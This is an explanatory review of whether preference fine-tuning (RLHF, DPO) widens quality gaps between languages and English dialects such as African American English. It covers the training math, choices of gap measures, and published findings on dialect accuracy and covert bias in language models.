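# Does preference fine-tuning widen quality gaps across languages and dialects?

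## What is preference fine-tuning, and what counts as a widening gap?

Preference fine-tuning, or preference tuning for short, is a late stage in training an AI chatbot. Developers take pairs of answers to the same question, with a judgement of which is better, and adjust a language model to produce more answers like the better ones. The judges can be people or other language models. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many open models are trained with a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO).

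Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) note in *M-REWARDBENCH* that developers mainly train and test reward models, the scoring models at the centre of RLHF, in English. But people also write to chatbots in Swahili, in the English of Lagos or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Preference tuning could improve the answers all these people get and still widen the gaps in quality between them. Whether it does depends a good deal on what one measures and which two models one compares.

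### From base model to preference tuning

A developer first trains a language model on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an open model that had received further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

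That further training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, and only the data differ. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that later work started from. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained on about 13,000 prompts, most of them in English. The eventual model was InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, most of them from other language models.

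Preference tuning comes next. An SFT example gives the model one answer to imitate, whereas a preference pair also includes an answer to avoid, and the judgement applies to the whole answer. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Lambert says this stage mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capability. If that is right, it makes sense to look for effects on dialect and formality here, since both are partly matters of style.

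### How a model learns from pairs

RLHF needs a way to turn "this answer is better than that one" into a number. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the difference between two scores sets the odds of preferring one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

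$x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If the scores are equal, the judge picks each answer half the time. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of being picked if it leads by one point, and an 88% chance if it leads by two.

The reward model is a language model, often a copy of the SFT model, with a small extra layer that outputs $r$ as a single number. Developers train it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over many pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the judge preferred and $y_l$ is the one the judge rejected. The loss is high when the rejected answer gets the higher score.

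Only score differences enter the formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone changes neither the predicted preferences nor the model that RLHF aims for. So if a reward model gives every answer to a Bengali prompt five points less than it gives the same answer to the English original, the training target is in theory unchanged. The harm comes when the reward model misorders answers to the same Bengali prompt, or scores good and bad ones nearly alike. Researchers therefore usually test reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.

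With a reward model in hand, RLHF trains the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives to prompts from the dataset $D$. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Without the penalty, the model could learn to give strange answers that score well only because they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

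This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal model takes the starting model's answers and reweights them by score. An answer that was rare at the start can become more common, but it begins from a low base. Some invented numbers make the consequence plain. Let good answers score two points above bad ones in two languages, and let $\beta$ be 1, so that the odds of a good answer rise by a factor of about 7.4 in each. If the SFT model gives good answers half the time in the first language and 5% of the time in the second, the tuned model gives them 88% and 28% of the time. The gap has gone from 45 points to 60, and the reward model treated the two languages identically.

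DPO reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution around, so that it expresses the score through the model's own probabilities, $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. They then put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The awkward $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs:

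$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $D$ is now the set of preference examples, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$; $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them.
- $h_\theta(x,y)$ measures how much more likely answer $y$ has become since preference tuning began; it is negative if the answer has become less likely.
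- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen starting model, normally the SFT model.
- $\beta$ again sets how tightly the starting model holds the new one, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\log$ the natural logarithm.

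At the start the two models are identical, $h_\theta$ is zero for both answers, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If the preferred answer then becomes twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.626. Each training step raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. If the dataset has no Swahili pairs, the loss has no Swahili terms, and any change in the model's Swahili is a side effect of training on pairs in other languages.

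### Languages, dialects, registers and what "better" means

A variety is any form of a language, standard or not. A dialect is a variety that belongs to a region or a social group. The standard variety is also a dialect, and its special position is social. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, points to the preferential treatment it gets from governments and schools. Most studies of English dialects compare other varieties with Standard American English. They most often study African American English (AAE), which some papers call AAVE or AAL. The line between dialect and language is partly convention. For example, some studies treat Nigerian Pidgin as a variety of English, though many linguists class it as a separate language. A lower-resource language has little text available for training models.

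Register is a text's level of formality, which can vary within any dialect. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 287 chatbot requests and translated each into six varieties of English, keeping the content the same. One AAE request mentions "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies", where the Standard English version has "keeps". They also wrote an informal and a formal version in Standard English. Without these controls, a difference in how a model treats AAE requests might only reflect their casual tone.

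Quality also has more than one part. The simplest is accuracy on a task. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and counted how often the model named the secret word. Accuracy is easy to compare between groups, but it doesn't measure fluency, meaning whether the output reads as natural and grammatical in its language. A model can solve a sum but explain it in clumsy Telugu, or pick the right letter in a multiple-choice test without writing any Telugu.

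To assess fluency, and open-ended answers generally, researchers tend to have people or a judge model compare the outputs of two systems. They often summarize the results as a net win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins minus the share it loses. If a preference-tuned model has a net win rate of 40% over its SFT version in English and 15% in Hausa (again invented), preference tuning helped more in English. These figures don't show which language had better answers before tuning. A judge model may also be worse at judging Hausa than English.

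The remaining kind of quality is answering in the variety the user wants. An AAE speaker may expect a chatbot to reply in Standard English, or may feel corrected by such a reply, even when it is accurate and fluent. Kou and colleagues measure how far replies move towards the user's variety, and leave it to speakers to decide whether a model should do this. Unlike a difference in accuracy, a difference between groups in how closely replies match their variety is a fault only when people cannot get the kind of reply they prefer.

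### How the measure decides the answer

Even with accuracy, where higher is plainly better, two careful analysts can disagree about whether the same results show that a gap grew. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, group A | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy, group B | 30% | 55% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10 | 15 |
| Ratio of accuracies (A to B) | 1.33 | 1.27 |
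| Ratio of error rates (B to A) | 1.17 | 1.5 |

Both groups improved, but group A gained more points (30 against 25), so the gap in points widened. Group B gained more relative to its starting accuracy (83% against 75%), so the ratio of accuracies shrank. Group A's errors fell by half and group B's by about a third, so the ratio of error rates rose.

Health researchers have argued for years over whether to measure gaps as differences or ratios. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) gives the example of infant deaths in the United States. Between 1950 and 1988, the difference between the Black and white rates fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, but the Black rate went from 64% above the white rate to 107% above it. The paper also shows that if a bad outcome becomes rarer in both groups and the absolute gap still grows, the relative gap must grow too. For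 language models, this means that whenever both groups improve and the leading group gains more points, the ratio of error rates rises. The ratio of accuracies can still fall, as it does in the table.

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026), a theoretical paper on fairness in machine learning, argues for comparing groups by ratios of bad outcomes because absolute differences ignore how common the harm is. Error rates of 1% and 2% are only one point apart, but the second group encounters errors twice as often. *Race and Mortality Revisited* points out that as an outcome becomes more common, ratios of good outcomes and ratios of bad ones tend to move in opposite directions, although the same forces produce both, so choosing one looks arbitrary. The same objection applies to language models, since accuracy and error rates are two ways of reporting the same data. Moonesinghe and Beckles recommend looking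 at absolute and relative gaps together. For language models, the gap in points is probably the best headline figure, provided that each group's scores before and after fine-tuning are reported with it so readers can calculate the other measures.

### Choosing the comparison, and scores near the limits

Measuring the effect of preference tuning requires comparing the tuned model with the SFT model it started from, because a comparison with the base model also includes the effect of SFT. Suppose a base model scores 8% on each of two dialects, then 45% and 35% after SFT, and 48% and 38% after preference tuning. The gap grows from zero to ten points during SFT and doesn't change during preference tuning. This matters in practice because Ryan and colleagues, in the main study that follows models through their training stages, found that most of the widening happened during SFT. They could not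 separate the two effects for Llama 2 Chat, one of their four chat models, because Meta never released the SFT version.

Recent recipes complicate the rule a little by adding reinforcement learning before or after DPO. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists open models whose developers published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage. OLMo 2 7B goes from SFT to DPO and then to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Apertus 1.5 8B has a round of reinforcement learning between SFT and DPO, so the fair comparison for DPO is the checkpoint just before it, not the SFT checkpoint. Kou and colleagues compare each stage with the previous one in ten open model lines.

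The SFT model may also already reflect preference tuning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT data for the conversational version of Olmo 3 include answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. OpenAI had already preference-tuned those models, so a model trained on their answers may pick up some of the effects. If it does, comparing SFT and DPO checkpoints will understate the total effect of preference tuning, including the tuning of the GPT models.

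Base models make a poor starting point for another reason. In Ryan and colleagues' guessing game, the Llama 2 base model scored about 5% and the Mistral one about 8% in every dialect. At 5%, no group can trail by more than five points. Because of this floor effect, near-equal scores could mean either that the model handles the dialects equally well or that it cannot do the task in any of them. On multiple-choice tests the floor is higher. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that guessing alone yields 25% on questions with four options. If the scores in the table above came from such a test, and the models guessed at random on every question they could not answer, the starting scores of 40% and 30% would include only 20% and about 7% answered without guessing, a ratio of three rather than 1.33.

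Ceiling effects can make a gap appear to narrow, because a leading group near 100% has little room to improve. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a test of mathematics across languages, found that the advantage of languages with plenty of training text shrinks as models get larger. But a quarter of its combinations of model and language scored above 90%. Excluding the saturated results weakened the effect from 0.265 to 0.188, which suggests that a quarter to a third of the apparent narrowing was an artefact.

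The reweighting formula behind RLHF and DPO can by itself either widen or narrow a gap. In the earlier example, the shares of good answers rose from 5% and 50% to 28% and 88%, so the gap grew from 45 points to 60. If the shares start at 50% and 95% instead, they rise to 88% and 99%, and the gap shrinks from 45 points to 11. A finding that preference tuning widens or narrows a gap is therefore hard to interpret without the starting scores.

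### Where a gap could come from

If a gap widens during preference fine-tuning, the reward model may be a cause. Lower pairwise accuracy when researchers translate a test's prompts and answers, or rewrite them in a dialect, and keep everything else fixed would be evidence for this. The same applies to DPO, because a DPO-trained model contains an implicit reward model. Gureja and colleagues test such models alongside ordinary reward models and language models that act as judges. However, a reward model's skew does not necessarily carry over to the chatbot trained with it. Ryan and colleagues found that the reward model behind Starling, an open chat model, ranked countries much as Americans do in opinion polls, but Starling itself showed little trace of that ranking. Stronger evidence would come from changing only the reward model between training runs and finding that the gap changes too.

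The base model is another possible cause of a gap. If it learned little Bengali, or handles AAE badly, preference tuning has few good answers to reweight. Signs of this would be a gap that exists before post-training, on a test not so hard that scores cluster near the minimum, or one that persists under very different kinds of feedback. Researchers can also examine the model itself. Yang checks whether the same content in two dialects pushes a base model's parameters in the same direction during training. She also forces models to read text character by character, to see whether the gap comes from the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens.

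A gap may also come from the people or models that give the feedback. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. GPT-4 provided the judgements for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied. The feedback is a plausible cause if speakers of a dialect regularly rank the same answers differently from the usual judges. The case is much stronger if retraining on the speakers' own rankings also shrinks the gap.

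In practice, these sources are hard to separate. Developers often build the reward model from the SFT model, so it lacks whatever the base model never learned, and they train it to match the judges' decisions, right or wrong. Low pairwise accuracy in Bengali could result from thin pretraining data or careless labeling as easily as from a flaw in how the reward model was built. Tests of finished models can narrow the possible causes, but only an experiment that changes one ingredient and holds the others fixed can identify which is responsible.

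## Does preference tuning serve some English dialects less well?

Ryan and colleagues first raised this question in a 2024 word-guessing study. Most of the widening they found in the gap between dialects happened during SFT, so the effect of preference tuning is still uncertain. Other researchers study how models describe people who write in a dialect, and whether preference tuning changes those descriptions.

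### The word-guessing experiment

Ryan and colleagues tested nine checkpoints from two base models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral v0.1.

| Base model | SFT model | Preference-tuned model | Method | Feedback from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | not released | Llama 2 Chat | RLHF | people |
| Llama 2 | Tülu 2 | Tülu 2 DPO | DPO | GPT-4 |
| Mistral v0.1 | Mistral SFT | Zephyr Beta | DPO | GPT-4 |
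| Mistral v0.1 | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling | RLHF | GPT-4 |

The dialogues come from MD3, the Multi-Dialect Dataset of Dialogues, in which pairs of American, Indian or Nigerian speakers play a game like Taboo. One player describes a secret word without using certain related "distractor" words, and the other guesses it. In one American dialogue, the clues for Steve Jobs include phones that everybody loves and a symbol of a bitten fruit. An Indian player first mentions a motorbike's accelerator, then asks what one turns on when it gets dark.

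Ryan and colleagues gave each model a short description of the game and the transcript up to just before the partner's correct guess. An answer counted as correct if it contained the secret word and none of the distractors. They left out games in which the human partner failed, so every remaining word could be guessed, at least by someone from the same country.

SFT raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points on American dialogues, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. Mistral started at about 8%, which implies scores of roughly 37%, 28% and 23% after SFT. On these figures, the gap between American and Indian English widened whether measured as a difference (from about one point to 14), a ratio of accuracies (from near 1 to about 1.6) or a ratio of error rates (from near 1 to about 1.2). OpenChat, built on the same base model, gained 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3 points over it on American, Nigerian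 and Indian dialogues. The largest gap in any of the finished models was 17.1 points.

Preference tuning changed accuracy much less. Accuracy on American dialogues rose significantly from Mistral SFT to Zephyr. No change from OpenChat to Starling was significant, although the Nigerian score fell the most. Ryan and colleagues read both results as hints that preference tuning adds to the disparity, but the evidence for this is weak. They would need to test the difference between the gains to show that accuracy rose more on American dialogues than on the others, and the changes from OpenChat to Starling could easily be noise.

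### Did SFT create the gap or expose it?

A base model can fail this task even if it understands the dialogue, because it may continue the transcript or name a distractor. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, one of the additional models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored below its base model under the original settings because it began with an explanation and ran into the ten-token limit. With its usual chat format and a limit of 100 tokens, it beat the base model and did best on American English. The form of an answer can hide what a base model understands in the same way, so SFT may have exposed a gap that was already there.

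A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that SFT did widen the gap. If the Mistral base model had understood the dialogues as well as Mistral SFT did, but given a usable answer only about a fifth of the time, it would have scored about 8% on American dialogues and 5% on Indian ones. Its actual gap was about one point. This evidence is weak, because a difference between 8% and 5% needs around 500 dialogues per dialect to be statistically significant. A stronger test would show the base model several solved examples first, or compare the probabilities it gives to the secret word and to other candidates.

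The dialogues also differ in content, since they are separate conversations with different clues about different things. Indian and Nigerian players may have relied on local knowledge that their partners shared but that is rare in the models' training text. If so, part of the gap comes from what the speakers talked about, and would remain if someone rewrote the transcripts in American English.

The order of the gains also isn't the same in every model. Yi-6B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI, had SFT but no preference tuning. It gained 7.4 points on Indian dialogues, 4.0 on American ones and 2.4 on Nigerian ones. Its SFT data were almost entirely Chinese, whereas Mistral SFT was trained on UltraChat, which is 99.9% English. The large American gains in the Mistral models may therefore come from something in their English SFT data. One exception can't establish that, and Ryan and colleagues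 could not test it because they used only released checkpoints, and their four model lines differ in SFT data, preference data and training method.

### Dialect gaps in newer models

Yang avoids the problem of differing content by using a revised version of ReDial, a benchmark of about 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each in both Standard American English and AAE. She tested eight released models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In all 16 comparisons, the models did better on the Standard American version, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. The table gives the results with reasoning. Its last column, calculated from her accuracies, is the ratio of error rates (AAE to Standard American English).

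| Model | Standard American | AAE | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3, larger | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 1.57 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 1.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 1.05 |
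| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 1.12 |

GPT-5.5's three-point gap means it makes about a third more errors when the same problem is written in AAE. The three most accurate models have the three largest relative increases in errors. Scale doesn't reliably help, since the larger model has a smaller gap in points in the Llama and Gemma families but a larger gap in the Qwen family.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 falls to 63.3% in Standard American English and 59.6% in AAE, a gap of 3.7 points. Several of the other averages without reasoning probably understate the gap, because six of the eight models solve fewer than 3% of the planning problems in either dialect. For Llama 3 70B, leaving out planning raises the gap from 2.9 to 3.9 points. The disadvantage varies by task and reverses in a few cases. With reasoning, for example, Qwen 3 8B solves 74.7% of the planning problems in AAE and 68.9%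 in Standard American English.

Yang tested whether any unusual text would have the same effect by corrupting the Standard American problems, for example by dropping 15% of the characters, and by translating them into other languages. In nine smaller models, these changes lowered scores by 0.04 to 1.23 points, while AAE lowered them by 3.09. The effect of AAE therefore seems to come from something more specific than unfamiliar spelling.

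These results show that the problem persists in 2026, but not where it comes from. A model might score 91% on Standard American problems and 88% on AAE ones after preference tuning. If it scored 80% and 77% before, tuning left the gap unchanged. If it scored 80% on both, tuning created the gap, and if it scored 80% and 70%, tuning cut the gap from ten points to three. OpenAI has not released the earlier checkpoints of GPT-5.5, so outsiders can't find out which case is closest to the truth. Yang notes that she can't identify the stage at which the disparity arises because she trained no models, though her tests found traces of it in both base models and reward models.

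### Measuring what a model associates with a dialect

A chatbot could solve an AAE speaker's problems perfectly and still describe the speaker as lazy. This bias matters most when a company uses a model to assess people, such as when screening job applications. It is also directly relevant to preference tuning, which developers use partly to stop models from producing racist text.

The usual test adapts the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings of the same content in two accents or dialects and rate the speakers. Since the content is the same, any difference in the ratings reflects attitudes to the way of speaking. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test for language models, called matched guise probing. One of their African American English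 (AAE) texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its Standard American counterpart has "I am". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gives to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word.

For texts with matched meanings, the association between a trait $t$ and AAE is an average of log ratios:

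$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(t \mid f(x_i))}{p(t \mid f(y_i))}$$

Here $x_i$ is an AAE text, $y_i$ is its Standard American English version, $n$ is the number of pairs and $f$ is the prompt around the text. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average. At 0.35 the trait is about 1.4 times as probable after AAE as after Standard American English, and at −0.35 the reverse is true. Because small changes in wording can shift these probabilities a lot, researchers average over several prompts.

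Hofmann and colleagues call the bias they measure covert because the prompts never mention race. To measure overt bias, they name the racial group instead of including dialect text.

They tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 2,019 matched pairs of tweets, and on further tweets with unmatched content. They compared the results with the Princeton Trilogy, studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which American students chose adjectives for ethnic groups, and with a 2012 replication. The adjectives that the models tied most closely to AAE were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans in those studies. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the top five for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. When the prompts named African Americans openly, the associations were much more positive.

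The bias also affected simulated decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for Standard American English. They also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. Larger models predicted AAE text better than smaller ones but showed more covert bias, so understanding a dialect better doesn't guarantee fairer treatment of its speakers.

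### Does preference tuning reduce the bias?

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. In the table, strength is how closely the model associates stereotypical adjectives with the group or dialect. Favourability is how positive the top adjectives are, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
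| Overt strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | yes |
| Overt favourability | 0.221 | 1.047 | yes |
| Covert strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | no (p = 0.3) |
| Covert favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 | no (p = 0.6) |

The distance between overt and covert favourability grew from 1.37 to 2.08 because the overt associations improved while the covert ones barely changed. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism on the surface and leaves it intact underneath. Their discussion goes further, describing models trained with human feedback as having stronger covert prejudice. The comparison doesn't support that claim, because the small rise in strength was not significant, but with only nine prompts it also can't rule out a modest change in either direction.

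The comparison between the two models also doesn't isolate preference tuning, because OpenAI built GPT-3.5 on a newer base model and gave it supervised fine-tuning as well. The likely explanation for the result is still persuasive. Common preference datasets contain examples that penalise open racism, but none that would train a model to treat speakers of AAE and Standard American English alike. Since the loss doesn't directly target covert associations, they would probably change little, or change only as a side effect.

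Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What*, ran the experiment that this comparison lacked. They measured the associations of the base model Llama 3 8B before and after training it on Anthropic's preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used DPO, ORPO and RLOO. ORPO, like DPO, learns directly from pairs of answers, but it compares the odds of the two answers and needs no frozen copy of the starting model. RLOO is a form of RLHF that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the average of the others.

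The base model's covert associations were less one-sided than those Hofmann and colleagues had found. Llama 3 linked both unfavourable traits (0.353) and favourable ones (0.230) with AAE, and was nearly neutral on those in between. All three methods strengthened the link to unfavourable traits, to 0.551 with DPO, 0.606 with ORPO and 0.426 with RLOO. But this score can also rise because a model has become more likely to use any of the listed words after AAE, good or bad. A fairer measure of slant subtracts the score for favourable traits from the score for unfavourable ones, or the score for high-prestige jobs from the score for low-prestige ones. The following figures apply this subtraction to the scores Barnhart and colleagues report. A positive number is a slant against AAE speakers in the covert columns and against Black people in the overt ones.

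| Model | Covert, traits | Covert, jobs | Overt, traits | Overt, jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| with DPO | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.24 | −0.25 |
| with ORPO | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| with RLOO | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (Meta) | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 | −0.54 |

No method reduced the covert slant. Barnhart and colleagues describe the changes as marginal, which is a fair description of RLOO but hardly of DPO. After DPO, the covert slant was two and a half times as large as in the base model on traits and four times as large on jobs. High-prestige occupations became about 30% less probable after AAE text than after Standard American text. In the overt tests, only ORPO made the trait associations favourable to Black people. The overt scores are noisy because they rest on only eight group labels, such as "Black" and "European".

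Meta's own chat version, Llama 3 Instruct, has had far more post-training than any of the experimental models. Its covert bias is slightly larger than the base model's, while its overt job associations strongly favour Black people. For jobs, this pattern resembles GPT-3.5's.

The three methods are hard to compare. The learning rate for ORPO was 160 times that for RLOO, and there is little sign that either method improved the answers. On 1,000 test prompts, one reward model scored the ORPO answers the same as the base model's and the RLOO answers barely higher, while a second scored both lower than the base model's. Only DPO raised both scores, and by much less than the difference between the base model and Llama 3 Instruct. Covert bias also grew most in the DPO run, where preference tuning worked best. That is a reason for concern, but it is a single run on a single base model, and the researchers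 trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), not the whole network.

The experimental models in the table skipped SFT, which developers normally run before DPO. When Barnhart and colleagues put Llama 3 through SFT first, the average shift in trait scores on matched texts fell from 0.175 to 0.053. They conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. However, the DPO run after SFT also took about half as many training steps and used a different optimiser, which may explain part of the drop. Either way, the large DPO effect in the table probably overstates what DPO does in an ordinary training pipeline.

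They tried adding AAE to the preference data, in case the bias came from a lack of AAE in the training data. They had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of the preference examples into AAE and ran DPO on the result. Trait scores moved towards AAE by 0.157 on matched texts and 0.257 on unmatched ones. These figures average over good and bad traits, so they show that the model linked traits in general more strongly to AAE, but not that its associations became more favourable.

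### Later tests of covert bias

More recent models show the bias too. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series rate each of the same matched tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three rated the Standard American versions higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. The effects were moderate for articulation, at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and near zero for determination.

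The ratings diverged further when the models saw both versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about half. Employers who rank candidates against each other may therefore get more biased results than tests of one text at a time suggest.

Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect in the prompt makes the bias worse in side-by-side comparisons, and present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group and showed no dialect text, while Kondapally and colleagues kept the AAE tweet in the prompt and labelled it "AAVE". Developers have trained models to avoid insulting Black people, and a question about how articulate a labelled tweet is may not trigger that training. All three models had already been through post-training, so we can't tell from these results whether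 preference tuning increased or reduced the bias.

These studies share a weakness in their tweets, which can differ in register as well as dialect. In one pair, "Ona phn with my grandma" becomes "I'm on the phone with my grandmother". The first version is also more casual and uses a texting abbreviation, so a model that rates it as less sophisticated may be reacting partly to register. Hofmann and colleagues answer this fairly well. They found that single features of AAE, such as "be" for habitual actions, evoked the stereotypes on their own, that texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly, and that noisy text and other dialects did not produce the same pattern. Register could still inflate the effect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) has a more tightly controlled dialect test, with 35 pairs of texts that differ only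 in a documented list of AAE features.

Almost all of this work concerns AAE. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the matched-guise method to Nigerian varieties of English and to decisions about housing. A language model generated the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so the texts may reflect how a model imitates Nigerian English more than how people in Lagos write it.

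## Does preference tuning help or harm languages other than English?

Preference tuning usually improves answers in languages that the starting model already handles well, even when all the preference data are in English. In languages the model handles badly, which for many open models include Swahili and Bengali, the same training can make answers worse. English often gains more than other languages, but the main experiment on this point used only 200 prompts per language, so many of the differences it found could be noise.

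### Four chat models in nine languages

Ryan and colleagues tested the models from their dialect study on two reading tasks in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. In TyDiQA, the model reads a paragraph and a question, then writes out the words that answer the question. Belebele has the same 900 multiple-choice questions in every language, and the model's answer is the letter from A to D to which it gives the highest probability.

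On Belebele, the finished chat models did significantly better than their base models in most languages and significantly worse in none. On TyDiQA, Tülu 2 DPO and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. Bengali scores fell in all four chat models, by 12.7% in Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% in Zephyr, 8.2% in Tülu 2 DPO and 0.8% in Starling.

Ryan and colleagues explain the pattern by the languages in the SFT data. Tülu's developers meant to train an English assistant, but 13.1% of their 1.32 million SFT examples are in other languages. Most of these came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. In UltraChat, the SFT data behind Zephyr, the share is about 0.1%. Tülu's data include 23,293 Korean examples and 9,137 Russian ones, against 4 and 13 in UltraChat. Bengali is almost absent from both, with 71 examples in Tülu's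 data and none in UltraChat. (The paper gives the 71 examples as 0.000058% of the data. The correct figure is about 0.005%, a hundred times larger but still tiny.)

The timing fits this explanation. On TyDiQA, performance in most languages had already dropped in Mistral SFT, before the DPO stage that produced Zephyr. OpenChat, which uses the same base model and shares some data sources with Tülu, did much better. But these SFT datasets also differ in their tasks and writing style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. *Multi-SFT* (2026) comes closer by comparing SFT on a multilingual mix with SFT on a baseline mix that has more English. The multilingual mix did better on multilingual tests in seven of nine models, while the baseline mix did better in English in seven of nine, mostly by a modest margin.

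The language of the SFT data clearly matters. But none of this shows what preference tuning does, because Ryan and colleagues' headline figures compare finished models with base models.

### Testing the preference stage by itself

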